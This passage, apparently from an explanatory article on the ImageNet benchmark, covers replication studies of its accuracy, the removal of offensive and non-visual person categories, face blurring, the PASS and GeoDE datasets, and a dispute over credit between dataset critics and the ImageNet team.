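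$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2.$$

Later programs lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did. AlexNet dropped by 12.5 points and the best program by 10.7. On average, each point gained on the old images brought 1.11 points on the new ones. If researchers had merely fitted their programs to the old images, the later programs should have lost the most, so the progress was real. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

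In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found a reason why the new images might be harder. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by the share of workers who accepted the label, using about ten workers per image. With so few votes, some unclear photographs get a high share by luck. This happened more often among the new candidates, which nobody had filtered before. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the average share was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

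People coped with the new photographs much better than the programs did. On ImageNetV2, the five people in the study by Shankar and colleagues scored within a point of their earlier results, while the programs lost 5 to 8 points even when several labels were allowed. On objects, the best person scored 99.8% and the best program 89.1%. The new images may be a little less clear, but that made almost no difference to trained people.

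### Where accuracy stands now

The 2017 contest was the last, and in July of that year ImageNet (2017) handed the tasks over to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. So there is no official winning score for 2025 or 2026. Researchers report their own top-1 accuracy on the ILSVRC validation images, usually called "ImageNet accuracy". The best programs scored close to 90% in 2020 and passed 90% soon afterwards.

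Further gains are hard to interpret, because a program can also raise its score by learning the quirks of the original labels. When Beyer and colleagues scored programs against their new labels, recent gains were much smaller than with the original labels. They suggested that the original labels were nearing the end of their usefulness for evaluation, but thought the benchmark was still good with the corrected labels.

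ILSVRC remains a common training set for comparing new network designs, and researchers also use it to study how to test programs. *ImageNetV2* and similar sets measure how well programs handle small changes in the photographs. Other studies examine the mistakes programs still make. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) used expert labellers and merged overlapping categories so that the remaining errors would be real ones. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) was still studying the effects of giving each image only one label, fourteen years after the organisers first allowed five guesses to get around the problem.

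## What was wrong with ImageNet's categories and images of people, and what did Russakovsky's group do about it?

More than half of ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people had labels that could cause offence, including slurs, and most of the rest named things that a photograph can't show. Russakovsky, Li, Deng and two Princeton students identified which categories to drop, leaving only 158. The group later located 562,626 faces in the ILSVRC photographs and showed that blurring them reduces accuracy only slightly. Neither project addressed the fact that the people pictured had never agreed to be in the dataset.

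### A gap in the 2015 paper

The 2015 paper answers three criticisms of the contest: that its photographs were too easy, that some labels were wrong, and that the scoring rules were too strict. None of them concerns the people in the photographs. This may be because only three of the contest's 1,000 categories are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), by Yang, Qinami and colleagues, reports that the full ImageNet had 2,832 such categories, known as the person subtree, with about 8.3% of its images. But people also appear in many ILSVRC photographs of other things, such as chairs, dogs and beer bottles.

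### What the critics found

In an early criticism, *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shreya Shankar and others showed that most of ImageNet's images came from Europe and the United States, and that programs trained on them did worse on pictures from other places. Two years later, Chris Dulhanty and Alexander Wong used programs to estimate the age and sex of people in ILSVRC's images. Men aged 15 to 29 were the largest group. According to VentureBeat, about 40% of the people were women and about 1% were over 60. These figures are rough because, as Dulhanty and Wong acknowledged, the programs may have been biased.

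Also in 2019, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to the stereotypes and slurs among the person subtree's labels in their essay *Excavating AI*. Their art project ImageNet Roulette, which opened to the public that September, let anyone upload a photograph of themselves and get a label from a program trained on ImageNet's pictures of people. Many of these labels were offensive or made no sense, according to *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* (Sharlach, 2020).

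Vinay Prabhu, chief scientist of the company UnifyID, and Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student in Dublin, went further in *Large image datasets: A pyrrhic win for computer vision?* (2020). They found pornographic images in ILSVRC itself, objected that nobody had asked the people pictured for consent, and suggested blurring faces. They also audited 80 Million Tiny Images, another dataset with categories from WordNet. MIT soon withdrew that dataset, and the professors responsible said the audit had alerted them to the problems, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*.

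These problems need different remedies. Deleting a category removes a slur, but it doesn't change where the remaining photographs came from or whether the people in them agreed to their use.

### Step one: offensive labels

When the ImageNet team built the dataset in 2009, it removed every category whose WordNet definition contained the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". WordNet doesn't mark all offensive words, so many got through. Yang and colleagues therefore had twelve graduate students from their department, who came from four countries, mark every category as offensive, sensitive or safe. Slurs and profanity counted as offensive. Sensitive labels, such as a religion, a nationality or "thief", might be harmless in themselves but could offend if someone applied them wrongly. The students were told not to mark a category as safe if they were unsure.

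They flagged 1,593 categories as unsafe, containing 600,040 images. Most of these categories were only sensitive, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist". In their 17 September 2019 announcement, Yang and colleagues counted 2,394 categories as either safe or sensitive, which leaves 438 that were offensive in themselves.

Twelve students in one department are a narrow group to decide what offends people, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. Yang and colleagues noted that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and planned to let website visitors report other categories as offensive. They also stressed that "safe" applied only to the word. "Epidemiologist" is safe, for example, even though nobody can recognise an epidemiologist from a photograph.

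### Step two: labels that a photograph can't show

A category that isn't visual tends to fill up with stereotypes, because search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word and workers tend to accept a picture that fits their expectations. Pictures in the category "Bahamian", for example, mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

To find such categories, Yang and colleagues borrowed a measure from psychology called imageability, the ease with which a word calls up a mental picture. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the 1,239 safe categories from 1 (very hard to picture) to 5 (very easy). The researchers mixed in 20 categories with obvious answers, such as "skier" (5) and "theist" (1), and discarded the ratings of any worker whose typical error on these was 2 points or more. They collected at least four ratings per category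 and stopped once the latest three all fell within one standard deviation of the average of the earlier ones. Categories that people disagreed about therefore got more ratings, and the average across all categories was 8.8 ratings.

The median score was 2.60. "Hobbyist" scored 1.20, "bookworm" 3.77 and "rock star" 4.86. The researchers used 4 as the cutoff, which left 158 categories.

| Stage | Categories left | Images left |
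|---|---|---|
| Whole person subtree | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Without unsafe labels | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Without labels that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

The measure has a weakness, because some things are easy to imagine but hard to recognise. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, probably because many workers pictured their own, but you can't tell from a photograph that a woman is someone's daughter. Unfamiliar words scored low even when they described something visual. "Cotter", a kind of Scottish peasant, got 1.70, while "peasant" got 3.36.

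Yang and colleagues also trained a program on 143 of the safe categories to see whether it recognised the more imageable ones more easily. It did, but the difference was modest, with 63.8% accuracy for categories scoring 4 or more and 53.0% for the others. High accuracy can also mislead. The program reached 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed ancient artefacts and no person.

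Stereotypes also remained in the categories that passed. Most pictures of a "mother" show a woman holding a child. The researchers wondered whether "bridegroom" and "Queen of England" belonged in the dataset.

### Step three: who is in the remaining pictures

Finally, Yang and colleagues measured who appeared in the pictures. They drew 100 images at random from each of the 139 remaining categories that had at least that many. Workers recorded the apparent gender (male, female or unsure), skin colour (light, medium or dark) and age group of the people who matched the label. The researchers chose these attributes because, of those protected by American anti-discrimination law, they thought only these could be seen in a photograph.

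To check the workers, the researchers compared their answers on some images with answers prepared in advance. If $A$ is the set of boxes a worker ticked and $G$ is the correct set, the worker's score on that image is

$$\frac{|A \cap G|}{|A \cup G|}.$$

Suppose an image shows a dark-skinned woman and a light-skinned girl. The correct attributes are dark, light, female, adult and child. A worker who mistakes the girl for an adult selects four of the five and scores 0.8. The researchers excluded workers who averaged below 0.5 and required at least two workers to agree on each attribute.

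Women appeared less often than men overall, and on average only 6.2% of a category's images had the label "dark". The categories with many dark-skinned people mostly matched stereotypes, such as rappers (66.4%) and basketball players (34.5%). "First lady" (51.9%) was an exception because most of its pictures showed Michelle Obama.

Yang and colleagues decided not to publish these labels, because a wrong label for gender, skin colour or age could distress the person in the photograph. Publishing them would have been the usual next step, and would have let others test whether their programs made more mistakes with some groups. The team instead designed a web tool that would use the labels privately. A user would choose a category and a mix, such as equal numbers of men and women, and the tool would remove images of the larger group until the mix was right. It would also always hold back 10%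 of the smaller group's images, so that users couldn't work out the labels of the missing pictures.

This protects people's privacy but wastes a lot of data. Sharlach gives the example of "programmer", where about 90% of the people are men. An even split would keep at most 180 of every 1,000 photographs. The tool can balance only one attribute at a time, since balancing two would leave too few images. Without the individual labels, nobody outside the team can compare error rates between groups. In *Fairness in visual recognition*, a set of slides from 2020, Russakovsky, Ramaswamy and colleagues listed other open problems, including the labels' validity, children's privacy and photographers' consent.

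### What the team actually removed

The team stopped downloads of the full ImageNet in January 2019, while the study was under way. The paper proposed deleting the 1,593 unsafe categories and only marking the other 1,081 as unsuitable for training, but the team seems to have removed both groups in the end. The winter 2021 release has 19,167 categories, down from 21,841. The difference of 2,674 equals the two groups combined, which would leave only the 158 in the person subtree.

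Sharlach wrote in February 2020 that the rebalancing tool would come with the next release. The project page of Yang and colleagues includes the paper but not the tool, so the team may never have released it.

None of this changed ILSVRC. Its three categories of people passed both tests, and most researchers who say "ImageNet" mean ILSVRC's 1,000 categories. Deleting categories from the website also did not change the copies that researchers had already downloaded.

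### Blurring faces

The group next turned to people who happen to appear in ILSVRC's pictures of other things. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) first located the faces by running Amazon's face detector on all 1,431,093 images and having Mechanical Turk workers correct its boxes. The corrections mattered because face detectors work less well for women and for some races, so a purely automatic method would probably have protected white men best. The workers also removed many false detections on animals. On 50 images of gorillas, they reduced the number of falsely detected human faces from 32 to 7.

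About 17% of the images contained at least one face. The share was 97.5% for bridegrooms, 59% for clothing, 48% for musical instruments and under 2% for birds.

The researchers then trained 15 neural networks on the original photographs, on copies with blurred faces and on copies with a grey patch over each face, and tested each network on the kind of image it was trained on. Blurring lowered top-5 accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points, and the grey patches lowered it by 0.7. Top-5 accuracy fell much more for objects that people hold or wear near the face, such as harmonicas (8.9 points) and masks (8.7 points).

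The researchers also tested whether networks trained on blurred images were still a good starting point for other tasks. These networks were about as good as those trained on unblurred images at recognising scenes and detecting objects, even when the object was a person. At judging features of faces, such as a smile, some networks did worse after training on blurred images and others did better.

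Yang and colleagues acknowledged that blurring faces doesn't guarantee privacy. Someone may still recognise a person from their height or clothes, and a photograph can also show a name or an address. They worried that blurred faces might give a false impression of safety. In a blog post, Prabhu pointed out a more basic problem, which is that a reverse image search can find the original picture from the blurred one. Blurring makes it harder to collect faces from the dataset in bulk, but it doesn't replace the consent of the people pictured.

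### A dataset with no people in it

In *PASS*, a 2021 paper from the University of Oxford, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues tried leaving out pictures of people altogether. They argued that a blurred photograph can still count as personal data under European law if the surroundings reveal who the person is. They also noted that many researchers use ImageNet only for pretraining, which means training a program on a large general collection before training it for a particular task. Newer pretraining methods don't need labels, so the pictures don't have to come from searches for particular words.

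They started with 100 million Flickr photographs and kept the 17 million whose licence allows reuse with credit to the photographer. Programs removed every picture in which they detected a person, and the researchers kept at most 80 of the remaining pictures per photographer. Paid annotators checked the rest and rejected about 2%, mostly for visible licence plates. The finished dataset, PASS, has about 1.4 million images, roughly as many as ILSVRC.

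Programs pretrained on PASS did nearly as well on many tasks as those pretrained on ILSVRC. They scored 38.0 on a standard test of object detection, compared with 38.7. They scored 64.9 against 65.0 at estimating human poses, although their pretraining images contained no people. They did clearly worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small images whose ten classes all appear in ILSVRC (81.0% against 91.6%).

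PASS is good evidence that much pretraining doesn't need pictures of people. But it has no labels, so it can't replace ILSVRC as a benchmark, and a program that has to learn about people still needs pictures of them. Asano and colleagues also found that most of the photographs with a recorded location came from Western countries and Japan, so leaving out people didn't reduce the geographic skew.

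### The dispute over credit

In March 2021, Birhane and Prabhu responded angrily to the face-blurring paper, which hadn't cited their work even though they had recommended blurring faces the year before. In a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, they accused the ImageNet team of a "tactical abdication of responsibility for all the mess in ImageNet" and of erasing critics' work, including ImageNet Roulette. They said they had tried several times to reach the team, and that Prabhu had presented their ideas in spring 2020 at a Stanford event that included Li. AI Business, in *Researchers blur faces in seminal ImageNet dataset*, quoted Birhane as seeing "a pattern of erasure of Black women's work".

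Russakovsky told *Wired* that an updated version would cite their paper. The 2022 conference version does, and it credits them with suggesting face blurring as one possible solution. Its review of ethical work on ImageNet still doesn't mention ImageNet Roulette.

The dates suggest that the team had the ideas first. Yang and colleagues wrote that they began their project on the person subtree on 1 September 2018, a year before ImageNet Roulette, and submitted the paper in August 2019. In a 13 October 2019 update to their announcement, they already listed face blurring among their plans, months before Prabhu and Birhane's paper came out. The team supplied these dates itself, but they are consistent with the halt to downloads in January 2019. Asano and colleagues present the removal of the person categories as a result of Crawford and Paglen's work. They therefore seem to have the order wrong,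 though the publicity may have affected how much the team eventually removed.

Birhane and Prabhu were right that their paper should have been cited. Researchers are expected to cite published work on the same problem even if they had the idea independently, and theirs was about the same dataset and remedy.

### How Russakovsky's views developed

In 2020 Russakovsky told Sharlach that researchers needed large amounts of data and that crowdsourcing was the most efficient way to get it, so the task was to do it more fairly. She described the paper's core message as "constructive solutions". Crawford and Paglen had asked whether anyone should sort pictures of people into such categories at all, and the paper left much of that question to users.

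After the rebalancing tool of 2020, Russakovsky's work relied less on repairing old datasets. In a January 2021 talk, *Fairness in visual recognition*, she used ImageNet's geography as an example of how a large dataset isn't necessarily representative. She also presented REVISE, her group's tool for finding differences in how a dataset portrays men, women and parts of the world. It can show, for instance, that annotators tend to write "man" when a figure is too small for anyone to tell the person's gender. The tool only reports such patterns, and people have to decide what to do about them. By 2023, in *Gender artifacts in visual datasets*, her group had concluded that differences between pictures of men and women were so widespread that removing them from a dataset was largely infeasible.

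GeoDE, also from 2023, was a new dataset designed to be geographically diverse. The group paid people in six regions of the world to photograph objects around them, instead of searching the web for images. The dataset has 61,940 images of 40 kinds of object and no personally identifiable information. It avoids most of the problems that critics had found in ImageNet, but it has less than a twentieth as many images as ILSVRC, and the group offered it mainly as a way to test programs.

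She also became wary of single scores. In the 2020 slides, she and her colleagues warned against fairness studies that report equal error rates for different groups but not overall accuracy, since a program can achieve equality by doing badly for everyone. "Evaluating AI Fairness: Benchmark Suites, Not Leaderboards", which she published in 2024 with Angelina Wang and Aaron Hertzmann, extends the argument to rankings. Different uses call for different kinds of fairness, and these can conflict, so no ranking can identify the fairest program. The article recommends grouping benchmarks into suites that show a program's harms and trade-offs side by side, with no overall winner.
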